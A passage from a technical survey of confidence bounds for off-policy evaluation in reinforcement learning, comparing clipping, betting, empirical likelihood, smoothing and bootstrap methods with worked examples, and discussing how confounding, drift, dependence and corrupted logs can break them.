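The multiplier must never be negative. Since ρG is at least 0, the multiplier is at least 1 − λv, which is positive as long as λ is below 1/v. A very large ρG only increases the gambler's wealth, so the rule needs no upper limit on the ratios.

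In the running example, take v = 0.2 and λ = 0.05. One round of betting has three possible results:

| Logged outcome | ρG | Wealth is multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| A, success | 0.505 | 1.015 |
| A or B, failure | 0 | 0.99 |
| B, success | 50 | 3.49 |

The true value is 0.5, so wealth grows by an average factor of 1 + 0.05 × 0.3 = 1.015 per round. The gambler loses 1% of it in most rounds, but an occasional successful B more than triples it. After 600 decisions with 5 successful Bs, 119 successful As and 476 failures, the wealth is about 26.

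Ville's inequality turns this into a confidence bound. If wealth starts at 1, never goes below zero and isn't expected to grow, the chance that it ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. Otherwise the gambler could stop on reaching 1/δ and have an average wealth above 1. For δ = 0.05, the threshold is 20, so a wealth of 26 rules out v = 0.2. The same bet also rules out every smaller v, because it produces more wealth when tested against smaller values. The lower confidence bound is the smallest v that isn't ruled out. A clipped empirical Bernstein bound typically needs about 4,000 decisions to reach 0.2.

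*Off-policy Confidence Sequences* (Karampatziakis, Mineiro and Ramdas, 2021) introduced this method to off-policy evaluation. The analyst can change λ as the data come in, and the bound stays valid as long as each bet depends only on earlier trajectories, though poor bets make it looser.

To show that a candidate v is too high, Karampatziakis and colleagues reflect the returns, as the clipped upper bound does, and the gambler bets that the mean of ρ(1 − G) is above 1 − v. If the gambler bet directly that ρG would fall below v, a single huge value of ρG could bankrupt the gambler, so the ratios would again need a known limit.

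A betting method can still require a known limit on the ratios. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), which tests causal claims about the inner workings of neural networks, divides each weighted score by a known maximum weight. This puts the scores between 0 and 1, so that a standard betting method applies.

The papers study single decisions, but the same proof works for whole trajectories. It requires only that, given the earlier trajectories, ρG is non-negative and has a mean of at most V. Both betting bounds therefore remain valid without support overlap, as the clipped bounds do.

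### Checking the data as they arrive

Ville's inequality covers every sample size at once. The resulting bounds form a confidence sequence, which satisfies

Pr(Lₙ ≤ V for every n) ≥ 1 − δ.

An ordinary confidence interval is valid only for a sample size chosen in advance. Suppose an analyst finds that an interval from 10,000 decisions is inconclusive, collects 5,000 more and recalculates. The final sample size depends on the data, so the stated coverage no longer holds. A confidence sequence remains valid even if the analyst checks it after every decision and stops whenever the answer is clear.

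Karampatziakis and colleagues use this for gated deployment. The old policy keeps running while a confidence sequence tracks how much better the new one would be, and the new policy takes over only when the lower bound on the difference is above zero. In a digit-recognition task where the true difference was about 0.17, this took 657 decisions with δ = 0.01. A direct trial took 440, half of them made by the new policy. The off-policy test took longer but didn't use the new policy until the lower bound was above zero. This version does use a known maximum ratio, which the researchers set to 100 by mixing uniform exploration into the logging policy.

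*Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* (Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extends the version without a limit in two main ways. It allows the behaviour policy to learn from earlier results, so the log can come from an adaptive experiment, and it adds a model that predicts rewards. A good model makes the values less variable, and the intervals stay valid even if the model is bad. Subtracting predictions can make the values negative, so the method caps the predictions to keep every value above −k, where the analyst chooses k. The bets must then stay below 1/(v + k). In simulations with predictable rewards, a larger k gave narrower intervals in large samples but wider ones in small samples.

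Their paper also gives a formula that computes a bound without searching over candidates. If the weighted returns have finite variance, the interval's width shrinks in proportion to √(log log n / n), only slightly slower than the usual 1/√n. In a simulation at fixed sample sizes, 90% intervals from betting were narrower than those from this kind of formula, which were much narrower than the clipped intervals of Thomas and colleagues. Waudby-Smith and colleagues caution that this comparison is far from comprehensive.

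The betting method assumes that V stays constant. In an experiment where V changed abruptly after 1,000 decisions, the betting sequence failed to cover it. The paper also gives a sequence for the average of V so far, which remains valid however V changes.

Later work uses these sequences as a component. *Anytime-valid Optimal Policy Identification* (2026) uses them to search for the best of several policies. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026) considers experiments that compare treatments across several groups of people. Bounding the effect in each group separately requires dividing δ between the groups. Weighting each observation by the ratio of its group's target share to its sampling probability avoids this, but gives large weights to groups that the experiment rarely samples.

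### Using the known mean of the ratios

Clipping uses the known mean of ρ, which is 1 with full support, only for the upper bound. *Empirical Likelihood for Contextual Bandits* (Karampatziakis, Langford and Mineiro, 2020) uses this mean as a constraint for both the lower and upper bounds.

Their method searches over every joint distribution of the ratio ρ and the return G in which ρ has a mean of 1. It finds the one that makes the logged data most likely, then keeps every distribution that makes the data almost as likely. The interval runs from the lowest to the highest mean of ρG among the distributions kept.

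In the running example, a log might contain 20 successful As, 80 failed As and no Bs. Every logged ratio is then 0.505, so a distribution with a mean ratio of 1 must put some probability on a larger ratio that isn't in the log. If the largest possible ratio is 50, the most likely distribution gives it a probability of 0.01, which is also the true probability of B. The log contains no information about the return at that ratio, so any estimate between 0.1 and 0.6 fits equally well.

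Like the published method, this calculation uses the maximum ratio, because it has to allow for an unseen decision with that ratio. With a higher limit, a smaller unseen probability can make up the difference in the mean. Empirical likelihood therefore makes better use of a known limit but still requires one.

Its guarantee is also approximate. The cut-off for "almost as likely" comes from a chi-squared distribution, which is correct only as n grows. Karampatziakis and colleagues computed 2,400 intervals from 40 classification datasets, aiming for 95% coverage:

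| Method | Coverage | Typical width compared with empirical likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical likelihood | 97.5% | 1 |
| Normal approximation | 91.2% | 0.99 |
| Binomial interval based on the maximum ratio | 99.6% | 2.89 |

However, Kuzborskij and colleagues found that the method's coverage fell below the stated level in their synthetic problem when δ was small. The lower bound was close to the true value on average but varied a lot between logs, so it sometimes exceeded that value.

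The betting paper of 2021 grew out of this work. Empirical likelihood maximises a quantity with the same form as the logarithm of a gambler's wealth, if the gambler bets on both ρ − 1 and ρG − v. Replacing the chi-squared cut-off with Ville's inequality makes the guarantee exact at every sample size. The resulting method, which is the paper's main one, still needs a known maximum for ρ, because a gambler who bets that ρ will be below 1 could go bankrupt if ρ is very large.

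The second bet made the intervals narrower. In tests with 1,000 simulated distributions, the two-bet version's coverage approached the stated 95% from above, while the version with only the bet on ρG was more conservative.

Betting on the ratios also requires support overlap. If β never plays B, every ratio in the running example is 0.5, and a gambler who bets that ρ is below 1 wins every round, so the gambler's wealth grows against every candidate value, including the true one.

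### Replacing the largest ratio with an average

A limit on the average size of ρ² can replace the limit on ρ. Metelli, Faccio and colleagues (2018), in *Policy Optimization via Importance Sampling*, consider policies that choose actions from normal distributions, as robot controllers often do. The ratio then has no maximum if π's distribution is wider than β's. But the mean of ρ², written d₂ earlier, is finite as long as π's variance is less than twice β's. (The paper prints the condition as σ_P < 2σ_Q, which is correct if σ stands for the variance.)

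Their bound comes from Cantelli's inequality, a one-sided version of Chebyshev's. With probability at least 1 − δ,

V ≥ average of ρG − √( (1 − δ) d₂ / (δn) ).

This bound holds exactly at every sample size. In the running example, d₂ is about 25.3, so with 10,000 decisions and δ = 0.05 the margin is 0.22 and the lower bound is typically 0.28. Its weakness is that δ appears under the square root, so reducing δ to 0.0005 raises the margin to 2.2.

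For long trajectories, the bound can need less data than unclipped empirical Bernstein. If the running example's decision is repeated five times, d₂ is about 10 million, and the bound needs about 20 billion trajectories for a margin of 0.1. That is half as many as empirical Bernstein needs, but still impractical.

The analyst also needs to know d₂ or an upper limit on it. For a single decision, the average of ρ² over β's actions is easy to compute at each observation, but the average over all observations depends on how common each one is. For trajectories, it also depends on how the environment responds. A safe upper limit is the largest value at any observation, raised to the power T, but this can be far above d₂. An estimate of d₂ from the logged ratios is not a safe substitute, because it is too low when the log is missing the largest ratios.

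Metelli and colleagues use the bound mainly for training. Their algorithm searches for the policy that maximises it and treats the part that depends on δ as an adjustable constant. The bound penalises policies far from β, but it holds only for a policy fixed in advance, so it doesn't guarantee the value of the policy the search selects.

### Shrinking ratios smoothly

Unlike clipping, smooth corrections have no sharp threshold. They shrink every value a little, and large ones more.

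Implicit exploration adds a small constant γ to β's probability, so the ratio becomes π/(β + γ). In the running example with γ = 0.01, the ratio for B falls from 50 to 25, while the ratio for A falls only from 0.505 to 0.5. The mean of the weighted return drops from 0.5 to about 0.3. *Importance-Weighted Offline Learning Done Right* shows that the drop is exactly γ times the average of G/(β + γ) under π. The change always lowers the mean, since returns are non-negative, so it is safe for a lower bound:

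V ≥ average of πG/(β + γ) − ln(1/δ) / (2γn).

The formula contains no variance term and no limit on the original ratio. It works best for single decisions, because over a long trajectory the product of β's probabilities becomes tiny, and a γ large enough to control the margin would remove most of the weight.

Logarithmic smoothing replaces ρG with ln(1 + λρG)/λ. With λ = 0.01, a value of 0.505 barely changes, 50 becomes about 41, and 10,000 becomes about 460. Sakhi, Aouali and colleagues (2024), in *Logarithmic Smoothing for Pessimistic Off-Policy Evaluation, Selection and Learning*, derived it by looking for the tightest bound in a broad family. They work with negative costs, but for returns between 0 and 1 the argument is short:

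1. The mean of 1 + λρG is at most 1 + λV.
2. The trajectories are independent, so the product of 1 + λρG over all n of them has a mean of at most (1 + λV)ⁿ.
3. By Markov's inequality, the product is at most (1 + λV)ⁿ / δ with probability at least 1 − δ.
4. Let S be the average of ln(1 + λρG). Taking logarithms and solving for V gives

V ≥ [ exp( S − ln(1/δ)/n ) − 1 ] / λ.

The logarithmic smoothing bound is the betting bound with a constant stake. Dividing the product in step 2 by (1 + λv)ⁿ gives the wealth of a gambler who stakes λ/(1 + λv) against the candidate v in every round. The bound is therefore valid at every sample size simultaneously, works for whole trajectories and doesn't need support overlap. Applying it to ρ(1 − G) gives an upper bound.

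The bound is also never lower than the implicit exploration bound with γ = λ/2, because implicit exploration shrinks each value at least as much as the logarithm does. This follows from the inequality z/(1 + z/2) ≤ ln(1 + z), which holds for all z ≥ 0.

One bound in the same family applies to clipped values and uses their mean square instead of their sample variance. That bound works best when the product ρG is clipped rather than the ratio alone, which supports the choice Thomas and colleagues made in 2015.

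Sakhi and colleagues compared five bounds using a classification dataset based on chess positions, with λ set to 1/√n. The table shows how far each lower bound fell below the true value, as a percentage of that value.

| Bound | 256 decisions | 16,384 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Self-normalised | 100% | 26% |
| Clipping, empirical Bernstein | 92% | 14% |
| Clipping, average square | 36% | 4.9% |
| Implicit exploration | 37% | 4.1% |
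| Logarithmic smoothing | 36% | 3.5% |

Logarithmic smoothing was also the tightest across about 500 combinations of datasets, policies and noise levels. The self-normalised bound did worst on the chess data. It did best in earlier tests by Kuzborskij and colleagues, but those tests did not compare it with any of the last three bounds in this table.

Two papers extend smooth corrections. *Sequential Off-Policy Learning with Logarithmic Smoothing* (2025) adapts logarithmic smoothing to training a policy on data that arrive in batches. The original training guarantee covers a single batch and can't be reused when the policy is retrained on all past data. *Log-Sum-Exponential Estimator for Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2025) allows rewards with no upper limit. It assumes instead that the mean of (ρG)^(1+ε) is at most some number ν, for an ε between 0 and 1. Like the divergence bound,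 this condition limits an average rather than the largest value, and an analyst would need to know ν to turn it into an interval.

### The bounds side by side

The next table applies the methods to the running example with δ = 0.05. As in earlier tables, it uses averages over the true distribution, so bounds from actual logs would vary around these figures. The smooth corrections and the average-square bound use λ = 1/√n. The self-normalised row assumes that each person responds to exactly one of the two actions, as that theorem requires.

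| Method | Lower bound, n = 500 | Lower bound, n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Divergence (Cantelli) | −0.48 | 0.28 |
| Self-normalised | 0 | 0.19 |
| Clipping, empirical Bernstein, good threshold | 0.06 | 0.34 |
| Clipping, average square | 0.05 | 0.37 |
| Implicit exploration | 0.09 | 0.34 |
| Logarithmic smoothing | 0.18 | 0.39 |
| Betting, best constant stakes | 0.19 | 0.40 |

The betting row is slightly optimistic because the best stakes depend on the true distribution. Logarithmic smoothing comes within about 0.01 of that row with λ chosen from the sample size alone. Both methods also work in the clinic example, where the variance of ρ is infinite. With 10,000 patients and λ = 0.01, logarithmic smoothing gives a lower bound of about 0.46 on a true value of 0.5, compared with 0.44 from clipping at the best threshold.

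Based on these results, logarithmic smoothing seems the better choice for a new analysis with a fixed sample size, and betting seems better when data are still arriving. The limit on what any interval can achieve applies to both methods, so they still have difficulty with long trajectories.

In the table below, "exact" means coverage is at least 1 − δ at every sample size. The support column shows whether that guarantee depends on the support condition. In the sides column, "both" includes methods that get their upper bound by reflecting the returns.

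| Method | Guarantee | Sides | Needs a known maximum ratio? | Needs support? | Suited to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping | Exact | Both | No | No | Decisions and trajectories |
| Self-normalised | Exact | Lower | No, but needs all of β | No | Single decisions with one correct action |
| Betting on ρG | Exact, at any stopping time | Both | No | No | Decisions and trajectories |
| Betting on ρG and ρ | Exact, at any stopping time | Both | Yes | Yes | Single decisions |
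| Empirical likelihood | Approximate | Both | Yes | Yes | Single decisions |
| Divergence (Cantelli) | Exact | Both | No, but needs a limit on d₂ | No | Decisions and short trajectories |
| Implicit exploration | Exact | Both | No | No | Single decisions |
| Logarithmic smoothing | Exact | Both | No | No | Decisions and trajectories |

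## When do these intervals miss the true value?

An exact 95% interval may miss the true value in up to 5% of logs, but in simulations it usually misses far less often. Thomas ran 100 trials at each sample size on the gridworld, mountain car and the advert simulator. The exact lower bounds had error rates close to zero. The approximate bounds, from a t-test or a bootstrap, had error rates that were mostly near the 5% target but sometimes above it.

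In 100 trials, a method that fails 5% of the time would usually fail between 1 and 10 times, so tests of this size can reveal a serious problem but can't distinguish an error rate of 5% from one of 7%.

Thomas's million-trial test, described at the start, was much more precise, but its samples came from a gamma distribution with a skewness (a standard measure of asymmetry) of about 1.4. The importance-weighted return ρG in the running example has a skewness of about 11, so the gamma test was a fairly easy one.

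### What the approximate methods assume

The t-test's lower bound is the sample average minus t × s/√n, where s is the sample standard deviation and t is about 1.65 for a 95% bound on a large sample. The formula has no limit on the ratios because it assumes that the sample average has a normal distribution. Thomas mentions a common rule that 30 values are enough for this. In the running example, even 100 are far too few:

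| Logged decisions | Lower bound is too high | Upper bound is too low |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | under 0.2% | 45% |
| 500 | 2% | 9% |
| 10,000 | 4% | 6% |

Each column should show 5%, but the t-test's lower bound misses less often than that and its upper bound more often, because the average and the standard deviation rise and fall together. A log with too many successful Bs has a high average but also a high standard deviation, which pulls the lower bound back down. A log with too few has a low average and a low standard deviation, so the upper bound is much too low.

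The bootstrap estimates the distribution of the average instead of assuming that it is normal. It creates thousands of artificial logs by sampling trajectories from the real log with replacement, then measures how much the average varies between them. Thomas uses 2,000 artificial logs and a version called BCa, which corrects for bias and skewness. Its lower bounds are higher than the t-test's, and its error rate is closer to 5%. But artificial logs contain only values from the real log, so if the real log has no successful Bs, they have none either. The bootstrap's upper bound therefore also fails in those 45% of logs.

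In their paper on variance, Chandak and colleagues give a theorem that the bootstrap's coverage is at least 1 − δ minus an error that shrinks as 1/√n, or as 1/n for more refined versions such as BCa. The theorem assumes that the estimate has a bounded third moment, and they suggest a lower bound on the behaviour policy's probabilities as an easy way to ensure this. The bootstrap can compute an interval without a limit on the ratios, but the theorem still restricts how large they can be. The theorem doesn't apply to the clinic example, where even the variance is infinite.

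UnO also has a bootstrap version, which can bound any property of the return distribution. Chandak and colleagues found its intervals significantly narrower than the guaranteed ones. But an analyst has to compute a separate interval for each property and loses the guarantee that all the intervals hold at once.

Other approximate intervals can also be unreliable when samples are small. *Reliable Off-policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) tested a different method in 200 trials and found that the method's 95% intervals could be too optimistic when there were fewer than about 200 trajectories or the trajectories were short. Kostrikov and Nachum (2020) prove in *Statistical Bootstrapping for Uncertainty Estimation in Off-Policy Evaluation* that bootstrap intervals around model-based estimates are correct with enough data and enough coverage of the new policy's behaviour, but they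 add that these conditions often fail in practice.

### A bias towards the old policy

Thomas's tightest bounds combined BCa with a self-normalised estimate, which divides by the sum of the importance ratios. With a single trajectory, that estimate is ρG/ρ = G, the logged return, so on average it equals the value of the behaviour policy β. The estimate moves towards the value of the evaluation policy π only as the log grows.

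When π is better than β, the self-normalised estimate is too low, which is harmless for a lower bound. In the advert simulator, it put the new policy's click rate at 0.484%, and the true rate was about 0.496%. When π is worse than β, small logs produce lower bounds that are too high. In one gridworld test, β had a value of about 0.97 and π was worse, and with few trajectories even the average of the lower bounds was above π's true value.

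Suppose the success rates in the running example are swapped, so that A succeeds 80% of the time and B 20%. Then β is worth 0.794 and π is still worth 0.5. About 37% of logs with 100 decisions contain no B. In those logs, the self-normalised estimate equals A's success rate, and a 95% lower bound is typically about 0.73, which is above π's true value. The ordinary importance-weighted average is about 0.4, so its lower bound stays below 0.5.

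Thomas argues that these errors matter less when the aim is to improve on β. A bound that is too high for π may still be below β's value, in which case the analyst correctly keeps β. When Thomas counted only bounds that exceeded the values of both policies, the error rates were reasonable. The argument doesn't apply when an analyst needs to know whether π meets a fixed standard, such as a maximum rate of side effects.

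### Resampling with a model

*Bootstrapping with Models* (Hanna, Stone and Niekum, 2016) proposes two bootstrap methods that use a model of the environment. One builds a new model from each artificial log and simulates π in it, so it needs no importance ratios. The other uses a model to reduce the variance of a self-normalised estimate. On mountain car and a task where a point must avoid cliffs, both methods reached tight lower bounds with less data than bootstraps of importance-weighted returns. Their error rates were roughly 5% or lower, although every method could exceed 5% with only two trajectories.

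The purely model-based method depends on the model being right. When Hanna and colleagues fitted polynomials to the cliff task, whose true dynamics are linear, the lower bound settled well below the true value. More data didn't help because the polynomials couldn't represent the true dynamics. The lower bound was still valid in this case, but a different wrong model could just as easily have pushed it above the true value. Hanna and colleagues derive a limit on this bias, but it is too loose to subtract from the bound in practice.

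They also found that the scale of the returns matters. Most importance weights are close to zero, which pulls a typical estimate towards zero. If zero is the worst possible return, this makes the estimate too low, which is safe for a lower bound. Their bootstrap bounds were overconfident before they rescaled the returns to make zero the worst possible value.

### Is a guarantee worth the extra data?

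Approximate bounds can give an answer when exact ones can't. In the policy-improvement experiments by Thomas and colleagues, the bootstrap could find improvements with as few as 50 trajectories, while the clipped bound needed several hundred. They note that medical researchers routinely rely on the BCa bootstrap. They also argue that if the environment changes over time, assuming a normal distribution may be a minor error compared with the error from that change. Even if it is, the two errors can add up.

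Hanna and colleagues recommend exact bounds when safety is critical and there is enough data. When data are scarce, they recommend choosing an approximate method based on how well the analyst can model the environment.

There is less reason to use the t-test now that better exact methods exist. In the running example, the t-test's 95% lower bound is typically about 0.17 with 500 decisions and 0.43 with 10,000. Logarithmic smoothing, which has a full guarantee, gives 0.18 and 0.39. The t-test's error rate of up to 45% is a good reason to avoid it for upper bounds on small logs. Model-based bootstraps can still be much tighter than any exact bound, because they use information about the environment that exact bounds do not use.

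### Effective sample size is not an interval

Many analysts report an effective sample size instead of an interval. Dutta, Liu and Tang (2026) argue in *Clarifying Uncertainty Quantification in Off-Policy Evaluation* that people read too much into this number. It is an approximation designed for self-normalised estimates, and it depends only on the weights. If every return in a log were 1, the self-normalised estimate would be 1 whatever the weights, with no error. If the returns varied, the same weights could give a very uncertain estimate with the same effective sample size. The number is even less informative about estimates from a fitted reward model, which may not use the weights.

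Effective sample size can also fall when the log becomes more informative. In the running example, a log of 100 As has an effective sample size of 100. Replacing one A with a B reduces it to about 4, although the log now contains its first evidence about the better action.

Dutta and colleagues suggest comparing estimators by the width of their intervals and using simulations to check how often those intervals contain the true value. The second check is needed because the narrowest t-test intervals in the running example come from the logs that contain no successful B. It requires knowing the true value, so good coverage in a simulator is weaker evidence about coverage in a real clinic.

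### Estimated probabilities and hidden confounders

Exact intervals also rely on assumptions, and clipping removes only the assumption that the importance ratios are bounded. Of the remaining assumptions, the hardest to meet is probably that the log contains β's true action probabilities.

Suppose an analyst in the running example estimates that β plays B with probability 0.005, when the true probability is 0.01. The ratio for B doubles to 100, and the mean of ρG rises from 0.5 to 0.9. With 10,000 decisions and a threshold of c = 100, the clipped lower bound is typically 0.57, above the true value of 0.5. A threshold of 10 would have kept the bound valid, but only by luck. The average ratio is about 1.5 instead of 1, so in this case the analyst could notice the error.

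Small errors in the estimated behavior policy compound over long trajectories. If each estimated action probability is 2% too low, the importance ratio over 100 steps is about 7.5 times too large.

Estimating the probabilities can still improve a point estimate. In the running example, the share of Bs in a log varies by chance. Using that share as β's probability of B cancels this variation whenever the log contains at least one B. But 37% of logs with 100 decisions contain none, and the estimate then omits B, so its average falls from 0.5 to about 0.35. For longer trajectories, Zhou, Hanna and colleagues (2025) prove that letting the estimated probabilities depend on more of the history reduces the variance in large samples but increases the bias in small ones.

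A larger log can't remove the error if β used information that the log doesn't contain. Suppose half of a clinic's patients are mild cases and half are severe. Doctors give drug B to 80% of the mild cases and 20% of the severe ones. Mild cases recover 90% of the time and severe ones 30% of the time, with or without the drug, so a policy of giving everyone B has a value of 0.6.

If the log doesn't record severity, the analyst sees only that half of all patients received B and gives each of those patients a ratio of 2. The mean of ρG is then 2 × (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.3) = 0.78, and with enough data the interval excludes the true value. Checking the average ratio doesn't detect this error, because the average is exactly 1.

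The problem disappears if the log contains the probability used for each patient, 0.8 or 0.2, even if it omits severity. Chandak and colleagues prove this for UnO and give the example of an automated loan system that used race or gender, which a new policy may no longer be allowed to consider. Because the software can record its own probabilities, an analyst can evaluate the new policy without seeing those attributes. If people made the decisions, the analyst usually needs stronger assumptions about what those people knew.

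### Dependent trajectories

The clipped bound assumes that trajectories are independent. Suppose a log of 10,000 trajectories comes from 1,000 users, each with ten nearly identical visits. The log then contains about as much information as 1,000 independent trajectories, so the main part of the margin should be about three times as wide as the formula gives.

Thomas's advert study treats all of one user's visits as a single trajectory, which avoids this problem. But Thomas acknowledges that this setup is a simplification, because different users' trajectories overlap in time and no one can know that a trajectory has ended, since a user may return after a long absence.

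Dependence also arises when β learns from earlier results, which the betting methods in the previous section allow for.

### Wrong limits on the returns

An interval can miss the true value if returns can fall below the minimum assumed for the lower bound or above the maximum assumed for the upper bound. Suppose a failed B in the running example causes harm that should count as −5, but the analyst assumes that returns can't be below 0. The true value of π is then 0.1 + 0.5 × (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−5)) = 0. In logs with 500 decisions, 37% contain no failed Bs. In those logs, clipping at c = 1 gives a lower bound of about 0.06, which is above the true value, so the bound fails at least 37% of the time instead of 5%.

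An analyst can often calculate safe limits on the return from the smallest and largest possible reward at each step. Chandak and colleagues note that a one-sided lower bound on the mean doesn't require the maximum return, and a one-sided upper bound doesn't require the minimum.

### When the environment changes

An interval can miss the current value of π if the environment changes, because it describes the environment that produced the log. Suppose B's success rate falls steadily from 0.8 to 0.2 while the data are being collected, and then stays there. The value of π is now 0.2, but B's average success rate in the log is 0.5, which corresponds to a value of 0.35. A larger log collected over the same period would only narrow the interval around 0.35.

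The UnO experiment with drifting recommendations was a hard case of this problem because the evaluation policy was nearly optimal for the future episode. It therefore favoured the items that were about to be most appealing, which were the ones old data could be most misleading about.

UnO's correction extrapolates the trend, so the analyst must choose a family of curves that can describe it. When nothing was changing, the corrected band was wider than the standard one.

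Many companies deal with drift by retraining often. Thomas and colleagues note that advertisers commonly retrain every day. This keeps the data recent but leaves fewer trajectories for each interval.

### Choosing a policy and testing it on the same log

The policy-improvement algorithm described earlier chooses a policy on one set of data and tests it on another. Nearly all the interval methods surveyed in *Statistical Inference in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) assume a policy known in advance. Thomas tried searching for the policy with the highest lower bound and then testing it on the same log, but the error rates in preliminary experiments were far too high.

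Even with separate test data, a team that tests k policies can have a chance as high as kδ of approving at least one bad one. (The 2015 paper on policy improvement prints this limit as 2δ for any number of rounds, apparently a misprint.)

Alternatively, the analyst can test each of the k candidates with a failure rate of δ/k. For 1,000 candidates and δ = 0.05, this makes the main term of the empirical Bernstein margin about 1.7 times as large and the final term about 2.9 times as large. The candidates must be fixed in advance, so a search that generates new policies as it runs needs separate test data or a bound that covers every policy it could produce.

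### Corrupted logs

All these guarantees depend on the log being accurate. Pinar Ozisik and Philip Thomas studied attacks that add false trajectories to the data used by safe reinforcement learning algorithms, and found that a small amount of false data can be enough to make such an algorithm accept a bad policy.

With clipping, one false trajectory can raise the average by at most c/n, but this limit gives little protection when c is large. In the running example with 10,000 decisions and c = 50, the lower bound is typically 0.34. Adding about 40 false records of B succeeding, or 0.4% of the log, raises it above the true value of 0.5. A lower threshold would make the attack harder, but would also discard most of the genuine evidence about B.

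A software fault can have the same effect as an attacker. If a logging error records each successful B twice, the log gains about 80 false successes and the bound rises to about 0.7.
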